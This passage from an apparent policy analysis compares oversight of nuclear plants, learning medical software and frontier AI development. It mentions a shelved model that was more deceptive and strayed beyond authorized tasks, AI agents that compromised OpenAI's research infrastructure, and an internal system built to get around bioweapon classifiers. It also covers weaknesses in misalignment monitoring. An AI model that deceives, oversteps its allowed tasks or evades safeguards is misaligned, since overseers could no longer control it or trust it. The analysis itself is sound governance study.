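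The number of inspection findings can fall because the NRC inspects less, even if plants are no safer. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted inspections and findings hit a low. They rose again from 2021 as inspections recovered. The NRC separates problems that its inspectors find from those that become apparent by affecting equipment or operations, and the rise was much larger for problems found by inspectors. The fall and rise were therefore probably due to changes in the amount of inspection rather than in plant safety.

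A drop in findings after 2026 will therefore be weak evidence that the cuts are safe. The commissioners also changed the test for which minor problems inspectors must document, and this will lower the count further. Shutdowns and near-accidents are more reliable measures, but they show a decline in safety only after it has affected the plant. The commissioners ordered an assessment of the changes' combined effects, targeted for December 2028, and authorized the staff to adjust inspections again if safety gets significantly worse.

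### Medical software that learns

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and normally reviews them again before a company makes a significant change. This works well for an artificial hip, which stays the same after surgery. But software that uses machine learning can improve when its maker retrains it on new data. If each retraining needs a new review, the maker has a reason to leave a worse version in use.

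In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA another option, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it agrees, the company can make those changes later without another submission.

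A plan can cover improved accuracy, new kinds of input data and some limited changes in how people use the device, but it should not change the device's intended purpose. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final guidance differed little from the draft on which changes qualify. It also covers labeling and quality control, and explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In August 2024 the FDA also proposed using such plans for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

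Suppose a company sells software that picks out chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads them first. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on images from more hospitals. Each new version must detect at least 92% of collapsed lungs and clear at least 90% of the other images when tested on X-rays that the company did not use for training.

The company retrains the software, and the new version scores 95% and 91%. The plan allows this change, so the company can release the new version. If the scores had been 97% and 86%, the new version would have detected more collapsed lungs but raised too many false alarms, so the company would have had to keep the old one. If the company teaches the software to look for lung cancer as well, that is a new purpose, and the company has to go back to the FDA however accurate the software is.

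The limits in this example are fixed. If the plan instead required each version to be only nearly as good as the last, accuracy could slip a little at every update, much as the cost of a software program can rise a little every year.

The plan must also control repeated testing. Suppose a version whose true performance is just below the limit has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

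### Approving the limits of change

In all three fields, the overseer approves a process and its limits, monitors what happens, and requires a new approval only when a change goes outside those limits. For example, reactor operators can modify a plant without asking the NRC first if the change doesn't alter certain license conditions and passes a set of tests. Under those tests, the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible.

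| Field | What the overseer approves | How the overseer monitors it | What needs new approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense software with continuing authorization | The team, its tools and its process | Automated security checks | Work outside the approved setup |
| Nuclear reactors | The license and the safety analysis behind it | Resident inspectors and event reports | A change that fails the safety tests or alters license conditions |
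| Medical software | The change control plan | Test results and performance in use | A new purpose or a change the plan does not cover |

Approving a plan for changes in advance saves the overseer's time for unusual changes and lets makers fix problems quickly. Its main weakness is that somebody has to foresee the kinds of change that will come up. If the overseer lists the changes the maker may make, an unforeseen change has to wait for approval, but if the overseer lists only prohibited changes, it goes ahead. Medical device plans list the permitted changes, which is safer but causes some delay.

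But even a planned change can have unexpected effects. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) describes software that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition. The software did much worse on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis. If the test images also showed many patients with drains, a company could retrain such software as its plan allowed and pass every test, and the software could still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

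The maker also usually decides first whether a change is within the limits. When Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant, it concluded that the new design did not need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked after less than a year of use, and engineers found unusual wear in many others. The designers' computer model had failed to predict the vibration that caused the wear. An NRC review might not have caught the flaw either, but the agency's inspector general later found that inspectors had missed a chance to question the company's reasoning. The plant never reopened. The five procedures that the NRC dropped in 2026 included the one for inspecting plant modifications, though inspectors will still check some modifications under other procedures.

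## Whether frontier AI development is a bounded project or a standing program

A company that gives its medical software a new purpose has to go back to the FDA. Frontier AI developers try to give every new model abilities the last one lacked, so an overseer can't treat the purpose of their work as fixed. Which older oversight mechanisms suit this work depends on whether it is a bounded project or a standing program.

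The argument that it is a standing program has four premises:

1. Nobody has agreed on an end state for the work.
2. Each model is the starting point for the next.
3. Developers change their models and use them internally both before and after release, so no model is ever clearly finished.
4. Several rival companies do the work at once, so it would continue if one of them stopped.

If all four are true, the work will go on until someone stops it, as a standing program does. Each is open to a serious objection.

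### Whether general AI is an end state

Developers announce goals, sometimes with dates. In 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Many people also regard general AI, which would match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, as the end point. On this view, frontier AI development is a bounded project with an unusually ambitious goal.

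*Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, reached the first of its goals, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI then continued toward its 2028 goal, which looks even less like an endpoint. Fortune (2026) described the planned system as one that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI wants it partly to make further progress in AI. Reaching this goal would let OpenAI build new models faster, so it would hardly be a reason to stop.

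Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the first test explosion, whereas researchers don't agree on how they would recognize general AI. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing a test in advance, as the leaders of the Human Genome Project did when they defined "complete". But a bounded project also has to stop when it reaches its goal, and no major developer appears to have promised to stop training models once it passes such a test. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to general AI first, but it would then have helped that rival, so the work would have continued.

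These goals are therefore milestones. An overseer could still use one to trigger a review if someone other than the developer judged whether the developer had reached it.

### Training runs as bounded projects

Even when a developer trains a new model from scratch, it reuses data, code, chips and staff from the last one, and increasingly uses that model to help build the new one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

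Continuity of this kind doesn't by itself make an effort a standing program. The Navy reuses its destroyer design, but each ship is still a bounded project. A training run likewise has a computing budget and an end, which makes it a natural place for a stage gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes regulating individual runs. Companies would at first have to notify the government of very large runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually get a regulator's approval before starting, much as rocket companies do before a launch. The regulator could also decide whether a risky model may be released. Belfield assumed that only a few companies could afford such runs, and only once or twice a year, so regulators could look closely at each.

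This describes a run well, but stopping one run may do little to slow the activity as a whole. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and the company restricted it to more secure research environments. OpenAI then measured how its computing for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, changed over the following week. The share going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

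Those figures suggest that total computing use fell by roughly 2%. If Astra-class work had been using 1 unit of computing, it lost 0.592. Other models gained 85% of that, or about 0.503. Since this was a 17.2% rise for them, they must have been using about 2.9 units. The total therefore fell by about 0.09 out of 3.9 units.

OpenAI meant the restriction to secure one model, not to reduce its research, so the restriction didn't fail. But it suggests that restricting a single model can leave the total amount of AI research almost unchanged, even when the restriction works as intended. A control on a shared service had a much larger effect. On July 20, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that all this training relied on, and reinforcement learning fell sharply.

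### Models that keep changing

Developers often update a model without changing its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had three dated versions. Researchers who asked for the model by its general name could get a different version after the default changed.

Kwon and Casper explain that models can change more freely inside the companies that develop them, because customers need stable versions while a developer's own staff can keep adjusting a model and connecting it to other systems. Staff may also use versions without the usual refusals of harmful requests, and let them edit experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes external oversight of this internal use as limited.

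However, developers choose how continuous these changes are. They could freeze, test and number each version, even for internal use. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a similar process in which every update requires evidence for reviewers, an explicit release decision and a way to return to the previous version. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes updates for a finite list of new tasks from open-ended training on a stream of new data. An overseer could approve the listed updates in advance, as the FDA does, and restrict open-ended training.

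This objection mostly succeeds for released models, because developers already have commercial reasons to offer fixed versions. They have much less reason to freeze their internal tools, because constant adjustment helps them and no customers complain. The premise is therefore true of how developers work now, but a rule could change that.

### Rival companies

The number of developers could shrink. Belfield expected the largest training runs to need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if costs kept rising, which would put them out of reach of almost every company. A government could also merge the remaining developers into one. But a single developer with no end state would still be running a standing program, as NASA does, so the classification doesn't depend on the number of developers.

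Rivalry affects what happens when an organization stops work. After Congress canceled the Super Collider, no other American laboratory took over its tunnel and continued the project. If one AI company closed, its researchers and customers would probably go to its competitors, and its computing capacity might too.

### The case for emergency governance

Some people accept that AI development has no natural finish but think that ordinary oversight would still be a mistake. If AI systems can do AI research, they can help build better systems, which could then do the research faster. This is called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach its full form safely. A few critical months could matter more than the years before or after them, and a government that relied on scheduled reviews might miss them. Suppose that automated research made five years of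 progress, at the current pace, in one year. A yearly review would then have to cover five years' worth of change, and a five-year review would have to cover 25.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rushing through such a period would probably go very wrong, because developers might not notice that they had built a system they couldn't control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Others, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have argued for going through it quickly to stay ahead of China. Either way, somebody would need the authority to act within days.

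The view may be right, but research may not speed up that much. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of how much work its agents do, because computing and other bottlenecks remain. It is also unclear when the emergency would be over. The wartime research office could close because everyone could tell that the war had ended, but nobody has agreed on an observable event that would mark the end of a critical period in AI.

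Leaving safety work until the period begins would also be risky. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its security. If an AI project leaked ideas at a similar rate, its rivals would stay close behind, and it would have very little time for safety work at the end.

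Even if a critical period comes, it would be one phase of a longer activity. A government could reasonably set up a temporary body to manage that phase, provided its founders write down what would cause the body to close.

### A standing activity made of bounded parts

Frontier AI development is fairly clearly a standing program under the four tests for telling bounded efforts from standing ones. It has no agreed end state. A training run has a budget, but nobody has approved a baseline for the activity as a whole. If legislators do nothing, the work continues for as long as investors and customers pay for it. The companies also expect to outlast any model they build.

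Frontier AI development is therefore a standing activity made up of bounded runs and releases. In Turner and Müller's terms, each company has a portfolio, a permanent collection of projects that share staff and money. Nobody manages all the companies' portfolios together, so "activity" fits better than "program".

A government could make frontier AI development a bounded project by taking it over and giving it an end state. Several people have proposed national or international projects, most of them named after older ones.

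### A Manhattan Project, an Apollo program or a CERN for AI

People who call for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program for AI usually want a large, urgent, well-funded effort. If they name an end state, it tends to be general AI, and the comparison doesn't include a plan for governing the results. The original projects are a warning, since the Manhattan Project left the United States without a coherent atomic policy and Apollo left NASA looking for its next mission.

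Martin and Halina, who study the history and philosophy of science, list five ways in which the Manhattan Project was different:

- Physicists had worked out most of the science before it began.
- The technical problem was narrow and clear.
- Many of the world's leading experts worked together on a single goal.
- A government at war paid almost without limit.
- The scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

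Their point about money is out of date. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in modern money and wrote, around 2019, that no AI project came close to that. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a single funding round of $40 billion. The point about science has weakened too, because developers have made rapid progress without a settled theory of intelligence. But the experts still work for competing companies, and the problem is still much less well defined than building a bomb was.

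Martin and Halina do see one similarity. The atomic scientists built what they set out to build and then had little say in how the government used it, and the same could happen to AI researchers. They think the electrical grid is a better comparison overall. It began in the private sector, grew piece by piece, needed regulation before it could work on a large scale, and has no end state.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and found that they often name the same differences between the two technologies: inspectors can detect nuclear material more easily than software, AI changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its danger. She argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would not work. That is a fair reason to study the history, but it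 gives little support for copying the Manhattan Project.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common template for international projects. It is a standing institution that has built a series of accelerators since the 1950s. Its member states pay yearly contributions roughly in proportion to national income, and their delegates on its council vote on the budget. A close copy for AI would have no stated end point, and the same council would keep governing it after each AI model was finished.

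People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different plans. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen applied it to a partnership with industry to build very large computing centers. Such centers could help European scientists and companies without giving any council control over frontier development.

### National and allied projects

Barnett and Scher describe a possible US national project in more detail, although they oppose it. The government might take over the AI companies, start its own project or form a partnership with industry. It would then race to build superhuman AI. The end state would be a "decisive strategic advantage", a military lead large enough for the United States to effectively take over the world.

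This is a real end state, but an outsider might find it hard to tell when the country had reached it, and testing it could mean war. Barnett and Scher leave as research questions how the world order would then change, how the country could avoid authoritarian rule and who would decide to change course. They suggest that aiming at one specific strategic capability might be safer than building superintelligence first and then looking for a use for it. Aiming at one capability would also make the project more bounded. They prefer an international halt until researchers have good reason to believe that development can resume without catastrophe.

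Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project that serves as a stage gate, since the partners would use the results to decide how much more to invest. Later they would bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The goal, however, is a lasting system for developing AI safely and sharing its benefits, similar to the international system for nuclear energy, with an International AI Agency to monitor compliance. The partnership is therefore designed as a standing program, and its plan for continued governance is clearer than the one for the US national project.

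### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has one large AI effort, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cites Apollo as the inspiration. The mission aims to use AI to speed up scientific research, so it is mostly a customer and partner of the frontier developers, not a competitor.

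Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one platform and update a list of national scientific challenges every year. The energy secretary reports on progress to the president each year. The order sets no end date or condition for finishing, and it doesn't require the yearly report to go to Congress.

The Genesis Mission aims to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade, which is about 7% growth a year. This target isn't a good end state, because people can measure scientific productivity in many ways and the benefits of research can take decades to appear. Scientists would also have no reason to switch the platform off after reaching it. Despite the comparisons with Apollo, the mission looks like a standing research program.

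After a year, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33, and the first new supercomputer was running. Companies had promised $2.5 billion worth of AI tools and computing. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

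Money from Congress has been harder to get. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for related work. As of late November, the department was operating on stopgap funding due to run out on December 11.

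Darío Gil, the official in charge of the Genesis Mission, calls it a "decade-long endeavor" and says it can't succeed at the intended scale without Congress. He also wants a law establishing the mission so that it can survive changes in politics, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

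### The missing budget vote

Gil has to persuade Congress to provide $1.2 billion, and members can demand demonstrations, ask awkward questions and refuse. A frontier developer can seek the same amount from investors, who mainly ask whether they will get their money back. This is the most important difference between frontier AI and the public programs that most of the older oversight mechanisms were built for.

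Congress can still pass laws about private companies, but the default is reversed. When neither the supporters nor the opponents of some work can win a majority for a bill, the work ends if it needs an appropriation but continues if investors pay for it, because opponents would have to pass a ban to stop it.

An appropriation also comes before the work, lets legislators raise or lower the amount, and covers nearly everything a public program does. Four possible substitutes have some of these useful features.

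| Lever | If officials do nothing | What it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriation | The money runs out. | Nearly all of a public program |
| Government contract | The contract ends on its expiry date. | Work done for the government |
| Liability | Development continues, and victims can sue after harm. | Harm that a court can trace to the developer |
| License | It depends on how the law treats expiry and renewal. | Whatever the law says needs a license |
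| Computing supply | It depends on whether buyers need a permit. | New chips more than installed ones |

Congress funds government contracts through appropriations, so it keeps its usual power over that money. But a developer with plenty of other customers can give up a contract whose terms it dislikes. The companies in the Genesis Mission are also giving the government $2.5 billion in tools and computing. That is more than five times what the Senate draft would provide for a year, although the two figures may cover different periods. An agency that depends on donated AI has limited leverage over the donors.

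Liability is the least like an appropriation, because a court acts only after someone has been harmed. It also works poorly for very large harms. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the harm. Hatz notes that nuclear liability laws often require insurance or a government guarantee. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance would make liability more like a budget vote, because a developer could keep operating only if an insurer renewed its policy. But the insurer would care about its own losses, which may differ from the public's.

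A license is a stronger substitute because it comes before the work and can cover a whole company. Belfield's approval for training runs would be a license of this kind. However, a regulator usually has to give legal reasons for refusing a license, whereas Congress can refuse money for any reason. Expiry dates may also matter less than they seem to, because under US administrative law a federal license for a continuing activity generally stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The license for Indian Point 2, a nuclear reactor north of New York City, was due to expire in 2013, but the reactor kept running under this rule for about five years until the NRC renewed the license.

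Computing supply is the closest match to money. Developers need a great deal of it, and an overseer can measure it and set how much they get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large computing centers are easy to detect, that a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer, and that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accepted oversight. Limiting a company's total computing would also avoid the problem in OpenAI's August figures, where computing withheld from one model went to others.

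But chips last for years, while an agency spends its appropriation and has to ask for more. If a government stopped all chip deliveries to a developer, the developer could keep training models with the chips it had. Better algorithms would also let it do more with them over time, a limit that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss hardware that would let someone enforce rules remotely, and chips that stopped working without a renewed permit would be much more like yearly funding. When they wrote, some of the technology for such controls still needed basic research. Legislators would also have to decide who issues the permits. If they left that to the executive branch, as they largely have with export controls on chips, the government would gain a means of control over developers, but the legislature still wouldn't have a yearly vote.

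## From capability thresholds to recurring risk reports at AI developers

No legislature votes each year on whether frontier AI development should continue, so developers impose many of the regular checks on themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy setting out such checks in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. Anthropic started with something close to a stage gate, then switched in February 2026 to something more like the institutional reviews of a national laboratory.

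### Thresholds as stage gates

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need once it reached each one. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

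Anthropic's staff therefore needed evidence before they could go ahead, as a weapons program does at Milestone B. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The 2023 version of the rule also let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the 2024 version extended this exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

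The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low, so it released Claude Opus 4, the more capable of its two new models, with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

### The three-day lapse

The first policy required Anthropic to test its models every three months. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits it once finished a round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the testers had not designed their tests around the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned.

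Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing to six months, because under the shorter interval its teams had been testing often instead of improving the tests. A fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would also require a new round.

The three-day delay probably did no harm, and a rushed test can be worse than a late one. It is more worrying that Anthropic, after missing the deadline, could set a new one without outside approval. NASA needs Congress's approval to continue a project that badly overruns its baseline.

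### Why Anthropic changed the design

Anthropic found its thresholds hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3 of the policy.

Anthropic added the automated research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, returned to a single threshold in February 2026, clarified that one in April and revised it in July. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the threshold applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

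Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If AI training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, it would have to become 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective in that time. Someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Also measuring against the original threshold, as the Nunn-McCurdy Act does with baselines, would help little because that threshold was unclear too.

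Anthropic's other reason was that if it paused while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, gave a fuller defense of it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He also thought that some of the safeguards required at higher levels, such as protecting a model from thieves backed by a government, couldn't be put in place without a pause that might last years.

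In his view, the old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. Making the classifiers hard to trick required help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy got them to cooperate. When a goal looked impossible, staff had no obvious way to start on it.

The point about pressure is convincing, but it may support a different remedy. If a developer can't judge its own models fairly when the answer might force it to stop, somebody else could judge them. Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy says outside bodies would ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. No outside body had the necessary expertise and authority, so Anthropic kept making those judgments itself and removed most of their consequences.

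### What the new policy requires

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and disclose where Anthropic departed from the practices described in the previous report.

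A report covers Anthropic's public models and any unreleased ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or automated research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds.

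The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trustees elect most of the board and cannot directly hold Anthropic stock.

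The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, which provides another check. Until July, Anthropic promised the full version to all staff with regular security clearance. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

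The company also keeps a roadmap of public safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In February it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, after comparing its system with bounties that ran from April to September.

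This was a good goal in that Anthropic could have failed to meet it and outsiders could understand the test. But Anthropic chose the goal, did the work and graded the result. The Department of Energy grades its laboratory contractors, which would probably get better grades if they graded themselves.

### The stop that Anthropic gave up

Critics say the new policy can no longer stop a dangerous model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the policy's most important omission to be the lack of a check that models must pass before deployment. Anthropic says developers should make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, but it judges the strength of its own argument. It still promises to delay development in some situations, depending on what its rivals do.

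| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead. | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has the lead |
| All rivals at its level have strong safeguards. | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
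| A close rival has weaker safeguards. | Nothing specific, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover |

The promises in the first two rows apply only to models that have crossed the automated research threshold, and the blogger thinks the situation in the last row is the most likely. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Critics responded by criticizing the race toward AI that can build itself, so the activated part may well concern automated research.

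Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that a report that admitted high risk but defended a release would cause much less alarm than a pause. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They would rather a company be honest about what it will do than leave a promise in place that it won't keep.

Karnofsky doesn't expect a voluntary policy to slow any frontier developer much. If he is right, the old promise to pause was unlikely to stop anything and was worth little. Still, openly breaking it would have embarrassed the company and drawn attention to the danger. A company that expects never to pause may also fail to prepare for a pause, and then be unable to stop quickly when it wants to.

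### What the reports and outside reviews found

The recurring reports grew out of a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Another Anthropic team and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

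METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic published one on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gave METR a revised version on March 3, so METR (2026) reviewed both. Anthropic's first full risk report also came out in February, and METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in May, again with an updated version to reflect Anthropic's planned changes. These reviews achieved more than most of the 50 studies of the national laboratories, because they at least gave Anthropic a reason to correct its reports.

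Anthropic published its second full report on August 14, covering its models as of July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered another disclosure more serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them did little screening.

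Anthropic later used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. The harm may therefore have been small. But the gap began the same month the stronger safeguards came into use, and was still open when the February report came out.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had objected to the missing gate, reviewed other errors that Anthropic had disclosed in August. For instance, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and had left unrestricted AI agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. thezvi now admitted having been wrong to doubt the value of periodic reports. A company that had to stop work whenever it found such an error might well be less willing to publish it.

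In METR's first review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that misalignment risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

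Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

METR had much more access to private data for the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement had no automatic effect, though under a binding gate it might have determined whether work could continue.

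The outside reviews also came late. METR published its review on misalignment 97 days after July 15 and its review on automated research 113 days after, by which time Anthropic had released newer models. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but only for the formal reviews it describes. METR could presumably have warned Anthropic sooner about an urgent problem, but the public would still have had to wait.

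### A gate that held

In September 2026, OpenAI used a gate to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company shelved the model because it fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing a Wall Street Journal story that said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

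The decision shows that a developer under heavy competition can hold back a model it wanted to sell. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic also recently reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. But the public waited only about a month longer for a new model. Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last years, and a short delay is weak evidence of whether a company would accept one that long.

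OpenAI also set its own standard and ran its own tests, so different leaders could have approved the model's release. The standard applied only to the release, and the company went on developing the next version. Outsiders learned the outcome but much less about the evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic revealed a good deal about the evidence but did not stop anything.

### How quickly a review goes out of date

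If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, a safety report becomes less reliable as models improve. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how fast that happens. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate, over *t* months it grows by a factor of

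2^(*t*/3.6).

| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times |

This calculation extends a trend in time horizons and doesn't forecast risk. A model with ten times the time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on its aims, its safeguards and what people let it do. The trend could slow down, and the measured time horizon depends on which tasks are used. For example, METR (2026) had already reported in June that AI agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks.

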